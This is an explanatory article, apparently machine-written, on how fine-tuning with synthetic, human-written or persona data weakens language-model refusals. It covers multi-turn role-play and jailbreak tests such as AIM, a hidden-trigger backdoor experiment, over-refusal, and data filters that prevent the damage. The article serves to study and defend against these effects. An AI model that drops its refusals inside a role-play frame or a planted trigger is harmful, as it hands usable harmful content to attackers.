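# How training on synthetic data can weaken a language model's refusals, and how multi-turn role-play tests reveal it

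## Refusal, synthetic data and role-play: what the reader needs to know

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers who turn one into an assistant usually also train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or instructions for a weapon. The model's *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests it declines to fulfil. Many developers now train their models partly on *synthetic data*, which is text that a language model wrote, and this training can lower the refusal rate. Developers can easily miss the drop because the model may still refuse a plainly stated harmful request but comply when the same request comes up inside a story, or late in a conversation in which the model is speaking as a character.

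### How a model learns to refuse

In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict an enormous body of ordinary text. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, point out that a model acquires most of its knowledge and abilities at this stage, while the assistant and its values usually come only afterwards. They also draw on the hypothesis that a model may learn to imitate many sorts of writer, kind and cruel alike, because inferring what sort of person wrote a text makes it easier to predict. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), alignment training then selects a harmless and helpful Assistant as the default among the characters that the model can already simulate. If this is right, the other characters may still be available, which is one reason to test a model's refusals while it plays another character.

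*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) comes next. Developers collect requests with example responses, and the model learns to reproduce the responses. For a request x and a response made of the tokens (word pieces) y₁ to yₙ, training lowers the quantity

−[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)],

where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the example. Refusals enter as ordinary examples, a harmful request paired with a polite no. The formula has no separate term for safety. So if a later round of training uses data without refusals, nothing in the formula itself holds the old refusals in place.

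A model can learn to refuse from relatively few examples. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a training mix with about 5% refusals is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. The estimate goes back to *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), in which adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 others made the models' answers much less harmful. With too many safety examples, the models began to refuse harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, which is called *over-refusal*. Later practice has stayed near these proportions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 89,642 safety prompts among the 2,268,468 in the fine-tuning set of its smaller reasoning model, or about 4%.

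Many developers then add *preference training*, which uses pairs of responses to the same request and makes the model more likely to give the better one. In the safety data for Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the preferred response to a harmful prompt is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. The rejected responses also include over-refusals, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. Language models wrote both responses in each pair. In *Olmo 3*, safety prompts make up about 6% of the preference data, and the last stage, reinforcement learning (the model tries out answers and a checker scores them), has no safety category. The smaller model's overall safety score still rose from 67.7 to 70.7 during that stage, so training without safety examples does not always do harm.

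Preference training can also lower a model's refusal rate. In an experiment in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), training on people's votes between chatbot answers lowered the refusal rate by 9.1 percentage points in a model whose pretraining had ended on web text, and by 6.8 points in one whose pretraining had ended on safety text. Those votes came from humans, so a fall in refusals after training is not by itself evidence that synthetic data caused it.

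### Four kinds of synthetic data

The most familiar kind of synthetic data is answers copied from a stronger model. A developer takes a list of requests, has a capable model answer them, and trains another model on the results. One reason to do this is to get more data. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) describes developers turning to model-written text as demand for data grows and worries about the supply of human writing increase. Another reason is quality. The *Olmo 3* team suspects that its smaller model trails the comparable Qwen models on knowledge tasks mainly because those models learned from Qwen's largest model. Models can also learn refusals this way. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, wrote the answers to the safety prompts used to fine-tune Olmo, so Olmo learned what to decline partly from R1.

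A developer can also train a model on *its own answers*. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) has two versions of each fine-tuning set, one with answers by the model under training and one with answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using the model's own answers requires no second model, and the text is close to what the model would have written anyway. Schaffelder and Gatt measured this closeness with *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, where 1 is perfect. Llama-3.1-8B had a median perplexity of 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on those of other small models and 7.04 on human ones. The same experiments gave no support for the idea that training on such familiar text leaves refusals intact.

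*Documents written to teach values* need not contain a request or an answer. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes the basic technique, synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes many texts supporting a proposition and the developer trains on them as if they were more pretraining data. That study used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each to implant false facts, including bad advice on baking cakes. Developers can use the same method to teach a model how an assistant should behave. Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written list of principles, into about 10% of their pretraining documents, reasoning that values added at the end of training may be only superficial. Their models resisted attacks on their refusals better than models trained without the reflections, so synthetic data can also strengthen refusal.

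The remaining kind is *persona dialogues*, in which the responses show a persona. Minder and colleagues define a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes; a speaker may be formal at work and casual with friends but keep the same values. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examines how far a trained persona spreads to subjects that the training never touched. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on how developers shape a model's personality, Lambert says that prompting a model to adopt a character works surprisingly well but is not stable. In experiments he describes, models given a character by system prompt easily abandoned it when told to drop the act, while models trained on a character kept showing its traits. Developers also have a commercial reason to train character. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August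 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within about a day.

These kinds overlap in practice. Lambert recounts that in its early character training, Anthropic had the model write questions relevant to a trait, answer them, and rank its answers by how well they fitted the trait. The resulting data was both persona data and a model's own answers. A developer checking a dataset should therefore record both who wrote the text and what character it shows.

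### Direct requests, roles and conversations

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, use a notation that makes the different tests easy to tell apart. They write a model's response as f(p, h, u), where u is the user's current message, h is the earlier conversation, and p is a *persona prompt*, a system message that comes before the conversation and tells the model whom to play. Training changes f, while prompting changes only p.

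A *direct request* puts a plainly worded harmful request in u and leaves p and h empty. In a *role-play test*, the model speaks as a character while receiving harmful requests. The role is usually set in p, but a user can also set it in u. In a *multi-turn test*, h contains earlier messages, which the model can see when it answers.

Suppose a household assistant has promised not to reveal where the parents hid a birthday present. If a child asks for the hiding place in a single message, that is a direct request. In a role-play test, a persona prompt casts the assistant as Albert, an old butler who is proud of knowing every cupboard in the house, and the child asks Albert. The test is also multi-turn if the child chats with Albert about his years of service and the rooms he looks after before asking about the present.

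If Albert says no in his own manner, that still counts as a refusal. In a real example from Lambert, versions of one small Llama model trained to be sarcastic, caring or poetic all declined to say where to buy steroids, each in its own style. A tester who looked only for stock apologies could miss several of these refusals. Researchers therefore often use a *judge model*, a language model that reads each response and scores whether it is a refusal or how harmful it is.

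Many studies report an *attack success rate* (ASR) instead of a refusal rate. The ASR is the share of attempts, or of whole conversations, in which the model gives the harmful content. The choice of unit can change the rate considerably. For most of their tests, Minder and colleagues sample five responses and count a success if any is harmful, which gives a higher rate than a single try would.

Multi-turn tests also differ in the pressure they apply. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on Japanese medical ethics with three-message conversations that grow steadily more harmful. On their scale, where 10 is safest and 1 most harmful, the median score fell from about 9.5 to 6.5 and then 5.5. Part of that drop comes from the test's design, because a conversation can open with a harmless question that a model can answer safely without refusing. Luz de Araujo and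 colleagues instead placed harmful questions after stretches of innocent conversation, up to more than 100 exchanges. At the start, their models complied more with a persona than without one, but they refused *more* as the conversation went on, so length alone does not necessarily weaken refusal.

### The four-cell comparison

To find out whether training weakened a model's refusals, and where, one needs four numbers.

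| Refusal rate | Direct requests | Multi-turn role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the synthetic data | … % | … % |
| After training on the synthetic data | … % | … % |

The upper left cell would show how often the original model refuses plain requests, which is the *single-turn baseline*. The upper right cell would show how well the original model's refusals held up in a role. Testers need this cell to distinguish damage caused by the training from an old weakness, though they may be tempted to skip it. If the original model already gave way to Albert's questioner, the new data did not cause that weakness. The lower left cell would show whether the model still refused plain requests after the training, and the lower right cell whether it still refused inside a role and a conversation.

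Training on synthetic data might weaken a model's refusals in multi-turn role-play while leaving its refusals of direct requests as strong as before. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to think this is possible. It presents evidence that a prompt can later activate character traits learned in fine-tuning if it matches them. A test that uses only direct requests might never include such a prompt.

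The comparison works only if the requests, the judge and the settings stay the same throughout. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends changing one variable at a time. The table follows this advice only partly, because its right-hand column introduces role-play and multiple turns together. A developer who finds a drop in that column would need to test the two separately to find the cause.

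Most published experiments fill only part of the table. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) fills a single row, and without long conversations. Refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4% when harmful requests were put in a role-play frame, but most of those comparisons also removed the system message, so role-play may not account for the whole drop. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also fill one row, using released models without training them further. Liu and colleagues come close to filling the right-hand column. In their conversations, two medical models scored lower than the Qwen3 models they were built from (4.50 against 5.60, and 4.85 against 6.40), but there is no matching test on direct requests. Schaffelder and Gatt tested models before and after training on human and synthetic answers, using plain harmful questions and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a refusal),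 all in single messages.

*Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a full comparison of how training affects refusals of plain harmful requests and refusals under role-play. It covers three models trained to play fictional characters, but it tests them with a mixture of five single-message jailbreaks, which is only a rough stand-in for multi-turn role-play. For Llama-3-8B, average refusal of plain harmful requests fell from 95.06% to 72.97%, and refusal under jailbreaks fell from 78.80% to 46.10%. For Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, plain refusals fell while refusals under jailbreaks rose slightly. In none of the three models did refusals fall only under jailbreaks.

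### What "halved" means

A refusal rate that goes from 80% to 40% has fallen by 50% in relative terms and by 40 percentage points in absolute terms. A fall of 50 percentage points from 80% would leave a rate of 30%. Writers easily confuse a 50% fall with a 50-point fall because both can be written as "down 50%".

Mistaking a relative decline for an absolute one is hardest to notice when the refusal rate starts near 100%, because the two figures are almost equal. Zhao and colleagues report that refusal on one set of plain harmful requests dropped from 98.46% to 74.78% and call this a decline of 24.05%. That is the relative decline; the absolute decline is 23.68 percentage points. If the rate started at 20%, a drop of only 10 points would be a relative decline of 50%.

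When refusal drops from 80% to 40%, the share of requests that the model does not refuse triples, from 20% to 60%. This share is not the attack success rate, because a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing usable. A safety score cannot replace either figure. A drop from 5.60 to 4.50 on the scale of Liu and colleagues does not show how many requests the model refused, and because that scale starts at 1, a score half as high does not mean the model is half as safe.

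## Checking ordinary synthetic data before training on it

A developer who wants to train on a large set of ordinary questions with model-written answers, without weakening the model's refusals, has little reason to distrust the data merely because a model wrote it. In several experiments, human-written answers weakened refusals at least as much as synthetic ones, and one kind of synthetic text made models harder to attack. The results depended more on which model wrote the text, what the text said and how the researchers trained on it. A developer can check some of these before training. The next section covers the further checks needed for data that teaches a character.

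### Harmless data and the loss of refusals

The worry about harmless training data dates to 2023, when Qi and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) recounts its two main findings. About 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers were enough to compromise a model's safety training, and even popular sets of harmless instructions could weaken it. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated one of those sets, Alpaca, so the 2023 paper was also early evidence that synthetic data can weaken refusals.

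Researchers often use Alpaca alongside Dolly, a set of about 15,000 questions with human answers. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, trained four models on each set and measured the ASR per request. Every model had a higher ASR after Dolly than after Alpaca on both benchmarks. Gemma 2 27B, for example, had an ASR of 63.2% on the HarmBench requests after Dolly and 51.3% after Alpaca. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in an unrelated paper also called *DataShield*, report the same order for Llama-3.1-8B. Its ASR on a set of direct harmful requests was 11.00% before training on either set, 61.75% after 10,000 Alpaca examples and 80.50% after 10,000 Dolly examples.

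So human-written data can be more damaging than synthetic data. But Alpaca and Dolly also contain different questions, which could explain the gap.

### The same questions answered by different writers

Schaffelder and Gatt removed this difference by keeping about 13,500 of Dolly's questions and changing only the answers. One Llama-3.1 model answered all the questions in each single-source set, while four models of similar size answered a quarter each in the multi-source sets. The small models had roughly 7 to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the medium ones 70 to 123 billion. The large models were Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the human answers and the small models' answers, and Llama-3.1-70B on every set. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the model's original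 ones unchanged.

They tested each version on 886 plain harmful requests and on 1,120 prompts that combined 40 such requests with 28 jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-70B scored each response from 1 (a refusal or a safe answer) to 5 (a detailed answer that plainly breaks Meta's usage policy). The table gives the average score and the share of responses that scored 4 or 5.

| Model, and who wrote its training answers | Plain requests: average | Plain requests: 4 or 5 | With jailbreak: average | With jailbreak: 4 or 5 |
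|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no further training | 1.18 | 1.25% | 2.46 | 38.03% |
| 8B, the model itself | 1.27 | 3.86% | 3.54 | 66.28% |
| 8B, four small models | 1.21 | 2.05% | 3.31 | 59.44% |
| 8B, humans | 3.11 | 47.22% | 3.24 | 54.47% |
| 70B, no further training | 1.31 | 5.45% | 1.56 | 14.06% |
| 70B, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.48 | 7.72% | 3.39 | 64.10% |
| 70B, the model itself | 1.33 | 5.90% | 1.84 | 21.89% |
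| 70B, Llama-3.1-405B | 1.26 | 3.52% | 2.13 | 30.12% |
| 70B, four small models | 1.17 | 1.92% | 2.51 | 39.55% |
| 70B, four medium models | 1.30 | 4.54% | 2.10 | 28.75% |
| 70B, four large models | 1.36 | 6.02% | 2.94 | 50.81% |
| 70B, humans | 2.21 | 23.70% | 2.96 | 48.39% |

On plain requests, training on the synthetic answers raised the share of harmful responses by less than three percentage points at worst, and in several versions of the 70B model the share fell. A developer who ran only this test would probably conclude that the data was safe. Under jailbreaks, the same training raised the share from 38% to 66% in the 8B model, and from 14% to 64% in the 70B model trained on the 8B model's answers.

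These figures are also close to the "halving" discussed earlier. If a score below 4 counts as resisting, the 8B model resisted 62% of the jailbreak prompts before training on its own answers and 34% afterwards. The 70B model went from 86% to 36% after training on the 8B model's answers. A response can score 2 or 3 without being a refusal, so these are not refusal rates. Single-message tests also don't show how the models would behave in a long conversation.

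The choice of source model mattered a great deal, but there is no simple rule for making it. The 70B model's refusals weakened least when it learned from its own answers. A mixture of source models was safer than Llama alone when the sources were small, but less safe when they were medium or large. After training on answers from four of the most capable models available to the researchers, the 70B model gave harmful responses to half of the jailbreak prompts. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models may each handle risky material differently, so that their combined answers contain conflicting signals. They did not test this, and they trained only Llama models.

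Training on human answers instead removed much of the models' resistance to plain requests, but it also made their responses worse. A separate quality score, also out of 5, averaged 2.79 for the human-trained 8B model on plain requests and 4.92 for the version trained on its own answers. One response from the human-trained model, made up of 52 nearly identical lines, scored 5 for harm and 1 for quality. Schaffelder and Gatt think that human text moves a model further from its usual way of writing, and that the model loses its safety training in the process. That would explain the results on plain requests, but not why the 8B model did worse under jailbreaks after training on its own answers than after training on human ones.

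Schaffelder and Gatt call a response dangerous when it scores at least 4 on both harm and quality. They report 36.3% for the riskiest version of the 8B model and 44.2% for the riskiest version of the 70B model. These figures are each version's share of the dangerous responses pooled across four versions of the model, not the rate at which that version gave dangerous responses. For the 8B model, 39.4% of all the pooled responses to jailbreak prompts were dangerous, and 36.3% of those came from the version trained on its own answers. If each version contributed the same number of responses, that version gave a dangerous response about 57% of the time (0.363 × 0.394 × 4). The same calculation gives about 20% for the human-trained version, although 54% of its responses were harmful.

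A version's share of the dangerous responses also depends on which other versions are in the pool. The human-trained 70B model accounts for 19.8%, 28.7% and 22.1% of them when the other versions learned from small, medium and large models, respectively, although its own behaviour is the same in all three cases.

### Preference pairs from several models

Developers also use synthetic data in preference training, where the mixture of writers can cause a more specific problem. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. For a request x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, DPO lowers the quantity

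−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed copy from before this stage, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. The quantity falls whenever the model comes to favour the preferred response over the rejected one. Nothing in the formula requires that safety be the reason.

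Wang and colleagues gave six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the same supervised fine-tuning, half of it on safety examples. They then ran DPO with 10,000 safety-related prompts, varying only the source of the two responses to each prompt. When both came from the model itself, a reward model (a model that scores responses) picked the best and the worst. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o scored the response 5 out of 5 for harm. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for three of the six models.

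| Source of the preference pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the model itself, ranked by a reward model | 16% | 3% | 29% |
| Both from a pool of 6 similar-sized models, ranked | 26% | 17% | 40% |
| Both from a pool of 11 models, ranked | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 27% | 25% | 41% |
| Larger model preferred, own response rejected | 50% | 62% | 68% |
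| GPT-4o preferred, own response rejected | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| Human-chosen response preferred, own rejected | 64% | 56% | 68% |

Training on a model's own responses gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) for all six models. This casts doubt on the common practice of treating a stronger model's answer as good and a weaker model's answer as bad. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the safety problem. When Wang and colleagues built general-purpose preference data in the same ways, average scores on five standard benchmarks hardly changed. Simple word-matching could also mislead, by greatly overstating the ASR. For an older Mistral model trained on pairs from the six-model pool, counting responses without refusal phrases gave an ASR of 89%, compared with 3% from the judge.

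Wang and colleagues argue that the models learned a shortcut. If GPT-4o wrote every preferred response and the model being trained wrote every rejected one, the model can lower the DPO loss by learning to sound less like itself and more like GPT-4o. The training curves fit this account. The loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps with GPT-4o pairs, but fell slowly with the model's own pairs. A simple linear classifier also separated the GPT-4o responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly.

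It is less clear what the shortcut consists of. Wang and colleagues took the pairs with human-chosen responses, which had given an ASR of 51% in one model, and removed possible clues one at a time. Matching the lengths of the responses gave 49%, cleaning up the formatting gave 60%, and matching their relevance to the prompt gave 53%, so none of these obvious differences was the main cause. Across the datasets, the ASR was lowest when the two responses were moderately easy to tell apart, presumably because pairs that are too alike contain little information about safety.

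A developer can use the classifier as a check. If it separates preferred from rejected responses almost perfectly, the model may be learning from the pairs to recognize who wrote a response. The evidence for this check is incomplete because the comparison leaves out the models from just before DPO. It shows that some pairs led to safer models than others, but not whether the worst pairs reduced refusals or just failed to increase them.

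A model's own outputs are not always safe to train on. Schaffelder and Gatt trained an 8B model on its own unfiltered answers to ordinary questions, and it became much easier to jailbreak. Wang and colleagues instead used safety-related prompts and had a reward model choose among the responses.

### Synthetic text that strengthened refusal

The value reflections of Minder and colleagues are the clearest case of synthetic text helping. A classifier graded each document in a 500-billion-token pretraining set from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Every document graded 3 or higher received a reflection, and so did an equal amount of harmless text. A Qwen model wrote each reflection by reading the document up to a random point and commenting on it in about 53 tokens. The reflections made up only 0.55% of the training text.

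Minder and colleagues then trained models with 3 billion parameters. They trained some on the reflections throughout pretraining, some only in its final stage, and some at both times. For comparison, they trained one model with ordinary pretraining and another without the harmful documents. All the models received the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 single-turn conversations, a tenth of which concerned safety.

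The tests used eight benchmarks. Three used direct harmful requests. Others rephrased the requests persuasively, set them inside role-plays or reused attacks that had worked on a different model. In the remaining two, another model or a search algorithm kept revising the attack. Averaged over all eight, every version with reflections had a lower ASR than both comparison models, and the versions with reflections in the final stage did best. We can't tell from this average how much of the gain would remain under role-play alone.

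The content of the reflections seems to have mattered. In trials with a smaller model, document summaries or third-person reflections improved resistance to jailbreaks only slightly, and reflections on only the harmful or only the harmless documents helped less than reflections on both. The models also did not improve simply by refusing more. The small versions refused 13.6% to 17.2% of harmless test prompts, compared with 33.2% for SafeLM, an outside model with a lower attack success rate.

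Minder and colleagues also tested fine-tuning data that did not match the persona in the reflections. In their standard fine-tuning set, the model that wrote the reflections also wrote the answers, following the same written principles and speaking as the same persona. The mismatched set kept the prompts but used the original answers from the public datasets. With this set, the persona's advantage in moral dilemmas largely disappeared, while resistance to jailbreaks depended much less on the match. A developer who follows value-laden pretraining with chat data from another source may therefore lose the values even though the model's refusals still look normal.

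The refusals could still be weakened. Changing the marker that introduces the assistant's turn removed much of the models' resistance to jailbreaks, even with no further training. When Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry-education examples, the attack success rate on one set of direct requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Including reflections from the start of pretraining gave no clear protection, but adding 3,000 of the earlier safety examples to the chemistry data kept the rate near 2%. A developer who used good synthetic data at one stage therefore still has to check the data for the next.

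### Comparing new data with the safety data

Hsiung and colleagues suspected that harmless data damages a model's safeguards most when it resembles the examples that taught the model to refuse. They argue that safety training on a narrow range of text produces narrow safeguards, which further training on similar text easily overwrites.

To measure resemblance, they ran each example through a model without safety training and recorded its internal activations at the last token, which form a long list of numbers f(z). The similarity of a new example z and a safety example z′ is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

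sim(z, z′) = f(z) · f(z′) / ( |f(z)| |f(z′)| ).

A value near 1 means that the model represents the two similarly. Hsiung and colleagues started with 7,774 harmful prompts and Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to them. They selected the 1,000 or 5,000 examples most similar to a later training task, the same number of least similar ones, and a random selection. They trained otherwise identical models on one of these safety sets each, and then on the later task. Attacks succeeded more often on the models whose safety data resembled the later task, by up to 10.33%. Since this was the largest difference they found, a developer should expect the check to help less in most cases.

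A second technique, clustering examples by their activations, needs no safety data. Hsiung and colleagues sorted the Alpaca examples into 20 clusters this way and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of requests for lists. The model's harmfulness score rose from 0% to 56.33%. Training on the 100 Alpaca examples that most resembled harmful data raised it only to 40.67%, while 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 75.0%. Dolly showed the same pattern, with scores of 68.67% for the cluster and 52.33% for the examples resembling harmful data. A small, uniform set of innocent questions can therefore be riskier than it looks, and synthetic data is easy to produce in that form.

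Anyone with the new data and a model to run it through can use clustering. Comparing the new data with safety data also requires the examples that taught the model to refuse, which many developers do not release with their models. Hsiung and colleagues recommend keeping those examples confidential, since an attacker could use them to choose the most damaging training data. That may be sensible, but it prevents outside developers from running the comparison themselves.

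This account is also in some tension with Schaffelder and Gatt's account of human answers. They blame text that is far from the model's usual writing, while Hsiung and colleagues blame text that is close to its safety data. Both could be right, because these are different distances. But a developer cannot assume that either more familiar or less familiar data is safer.

### Screening out risky examples

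Running a content filter over individual examples works poorly when the data is already harmless. Zhang and colleagues had Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text, rank the examples in Dolly, and then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,000 it ranked safest. The ASR on direct requests rose to 55.25%, whereas training on 1,000 random examples raised it to only 21.50%. The filter did help on Alpaca, where the ASR was 18.75% with filtered examples and 26.25% with random ones. A content filter can still catch openly harmful answers in a synthetic dataset, but a clean result is weak evidence that the model will keep refusing harmful requests.

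Zhang and colleagues' own filter starts from a different idea of what goes wrong. They found that fine-tuned models could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but had become more inclined to comply with both. So they looked for examples that push a model towards compliance. They took 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and averaged the model's activations for each kind of response. Subtracting the average for refusals from the average for harmful answers gives a direction v, which stands for compliance. The risk score of a training example is

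score = ( h(y′) − h(y) ) · v,

where h(y′) is the average activation for the answer in the dataset and h(y) is the one for the answer that the model would have given by itself. To save time, they estimate h(y) from the last token of the prompt instead of generating an answer. The developer removes the fifth of the data with the highest scores and trains on the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B the results were as follows.

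| ASR on | Before training | Alpaca, unfiltered | Alpaca, filtered | Dolly, unfiltered | Dolly, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectHarm4 | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% | 80.50% | 47.00% |
| HarmBench | 9.50% | 47.50% | 14.50% | 80.00% | 37.50% |
| HEx-PHI | 7.93% | 34.48% | 10.34% | 59.66% | 17.93% |

Filtering prevented much of the damage, and the model trained on filtered Alpaca data scored close to the original model on two of the three benchmarks. The model trained on filtered Dolly data was still two to four times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues report a similar pattern for two other models, though several rows of those results are identical for both models, which suggests a copying error.

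They also noticed that the riskiest examples tended to be open-ended questions with long answers. But filtering by length alone could miss harmful examples. In Schaffelder and Gatt's data, the human answers did the most harm on plain requests, even though they averaged 79 tokens and the synthetic answers averaged 243.

A score of this kind belongs to one model, so a developer has to compute it again for the next. Wu and colleagues try to avoid this by scoring the data with three reference models from different families and reusing the result. In each reference model they find the 16 main directions that the activations take for unsafe responses, and another 16 for safe ones. For an example with activation h, the quantity

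φ(h, U) = ‖UUᵀh‖² / ‖h‖²

gives the share of h, by squared length, that lies within a set of directions U. The risk score is φ for the unsafe directions minus φ for the safe ones, averaged over the three models.

Wu and colleagues then trained four models that had not been used in the scoring. Averaged over both datasets and both benchmarks, the ASR was 48.0% without filtering, 42.4% after removing a random fifth of the examples, and 15.1% after removing the riskiest fifth. The comparison with random removal is worth copying because it shows that the drop did not come just from training on less data. The models' usefulness, which Wu and colleagues measured as a win rate, fell only from 68.1% to 67.7%. Scoring about 14,000 examples took 64 minutes.

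Their other version keeps every example but leaves the risky passages out of the training loss. It deletes the terms for those tokens from the fine-tuning formula given earlier, so the model still processes the passage as context but is not trained to produce it. An activation reflects everything that came before it, so a harmless sentence after a risky one can also score high. Wu and colleagues therefore find the risky passages by measuring how much the score rises from one token to the next. This version brought the average ASR to 14.9%. However, they do not report the four models' rates before any fine-tuning, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the original damage the filter prevented.

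Both filters score examples one at a time, so they would miss a danger that arises only from combining synthetic data, such as the conflict that Schaffelder and Gatt suspect between several large source models. Zhang and colleagues' score also has trouble with a model's own answers. If the dataset's answer is the one the model would have given anyway, h(y′) and h(y) are the same and the exact score is zero. The quicker estimate would not be exactly zero, but it would no longer measure a change in the answer. Yet training Llama-3.1-8B on its own answers raised its rate of harmful responses under jailbreaks from 38% to 66%, with hardly any change on plain requests. The benchmarks in both papers consist of harmful requests, not conversations, so a filter could do well on them and still let such data through.

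## Checking persona and character data before training on it

Data that teaches a model to speak as a character needs further checks, because it can weaken refusals even when its questions are harmless. Suppose a developer trains the household assistant on thousands of dialogues in which Albert, the old butler, answers questions about silver polish and train times. If Albert never declines anything, every dialogue pairs staying in character with answering. A typical refusal also drops the character, often with a remark about being an AI. Role-play prompts may forbid that remark. One prompt that Zhao and colleagues took from earlier work tells the model not to reveal that it is an AI.

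Albert could refuse in character, so a data builder might avoid the conflict by writing refusals in his voice. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments on persona training have mostly measured what happens to a model's refusals or traits without testing why.

### Heroes and villains

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B separately on each of 95 characters from RoleBench, a largely machine-written dataset of instructions with in-character answers. The drop in refusals, whose average is given earlier, varied widely between characters. The model playing Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one playing Gaston, the vain hunter in *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The model playing Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%, and the one playing a character called Queen Catherine refused 94.0%.

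These four are among ten characters that Zhao and colleagues studied more closely. They chose four that were mostly good, four that were mostly bad and two that were hard to classify, but admit that these labels are subjective.

For this group, they also report results for each of their five jailbreaks separately. One, AIM, is close to a role-play test because it tells the model to play a character without morals. The AIM test uses 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection that Zhao and colleagues also used for direct requests. The table shows average refusal rates for the ten characters after training that changed all the model's weights.

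| Model | Direct, before | Direct, after | AIM, before | AIM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 98.46% | 76.40% | 100% | 53.20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.04% | 88.19% | 92% | 68.20% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.42% | 93.12% | 6% | 7.50% |

Llama's refusals nearly halved under AIM, while its refusals of direct requests fell by less than a quarter. Qwen's refusals also fell more under AIM than on direct requests. Gemma already complied under AIM before the training, so its low score afterwards doesn't show whether the role-play data had an effect.

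Qwen's average over all five jailbreaks hid this drop because refusals rose under three of the others. Two of those three disguise the request as a cipher or as computer code. Zhao and colleagues suspect that role-play training made the models worse at reading the disguised requests. If so, the extra refusals don't mean that the models became safer.

The training method also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues used LoRA instead, Llama still refused 92.6% of the AIM requests but only 87.75% of the direct ones, so in this case the direct test showed the larger drop.

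### Bad traits taught with innocent questions

Flattering or overconfident characters can be dangerous, not just the obvious villains. For *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, GPT-5 answered 6,000 user questions in each of three domains: health, career development and car maintenance. It answered them as an evil character, a sycophantic one and a "hallucinating" one, which confidently made things up. One user asked about an ankle that hurt after cold showers. The evil character advised ignoring it and relished the thought of it getting worse, the sycophantic one praised the user's powers of observation, and the hallucinating one diagnosed a disease that does not exist.

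The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on these answers, then tested the models with 100 malicious requests, each framed to appeal to the trained trait. An attack counted as successful only if the response contained usable harmful content. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) per request.

| Trained character | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
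|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 1% | 76% | 0% | 81% |
| Sycophantic | 0% | 56% | 0% | 45% |
| Hallucinating | 0% | 72% | 0% | 81% |

Direct requests might well have missed these failures, but the paper gives no refusal rate on them for these models. It reports only that some direct requests failed on the evil model, and gives no count.

A related experiment with a hidden trigger provides better evidence. The researchers trained models on 500 questions that began with a trigger phrase and were answered in the bad character, plus 500 questions without the trigger that were answered normally. Without the trigger, the models refused 92% to 97% of malicious requests. With the trigger and a matching framing, they gave harmful content for 44% to 95% of such requests. A tester who sent only direct requests would have found almost nothing wrong. But half of this training data showed normal answers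 without the trigger, and the plain character data had no such examples. We therefore can't assume that the models trained only on a character would refuse direct requests as often.

Two other common checks would have given little warning. The models trained on evil answers scored about as well as before on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Scoring how strongly each model showed its trait on ordinary questions would also have been misleading, because the evil models showed theirs less than the sycophantic and hallucinating models did but were at least as easy to attack.

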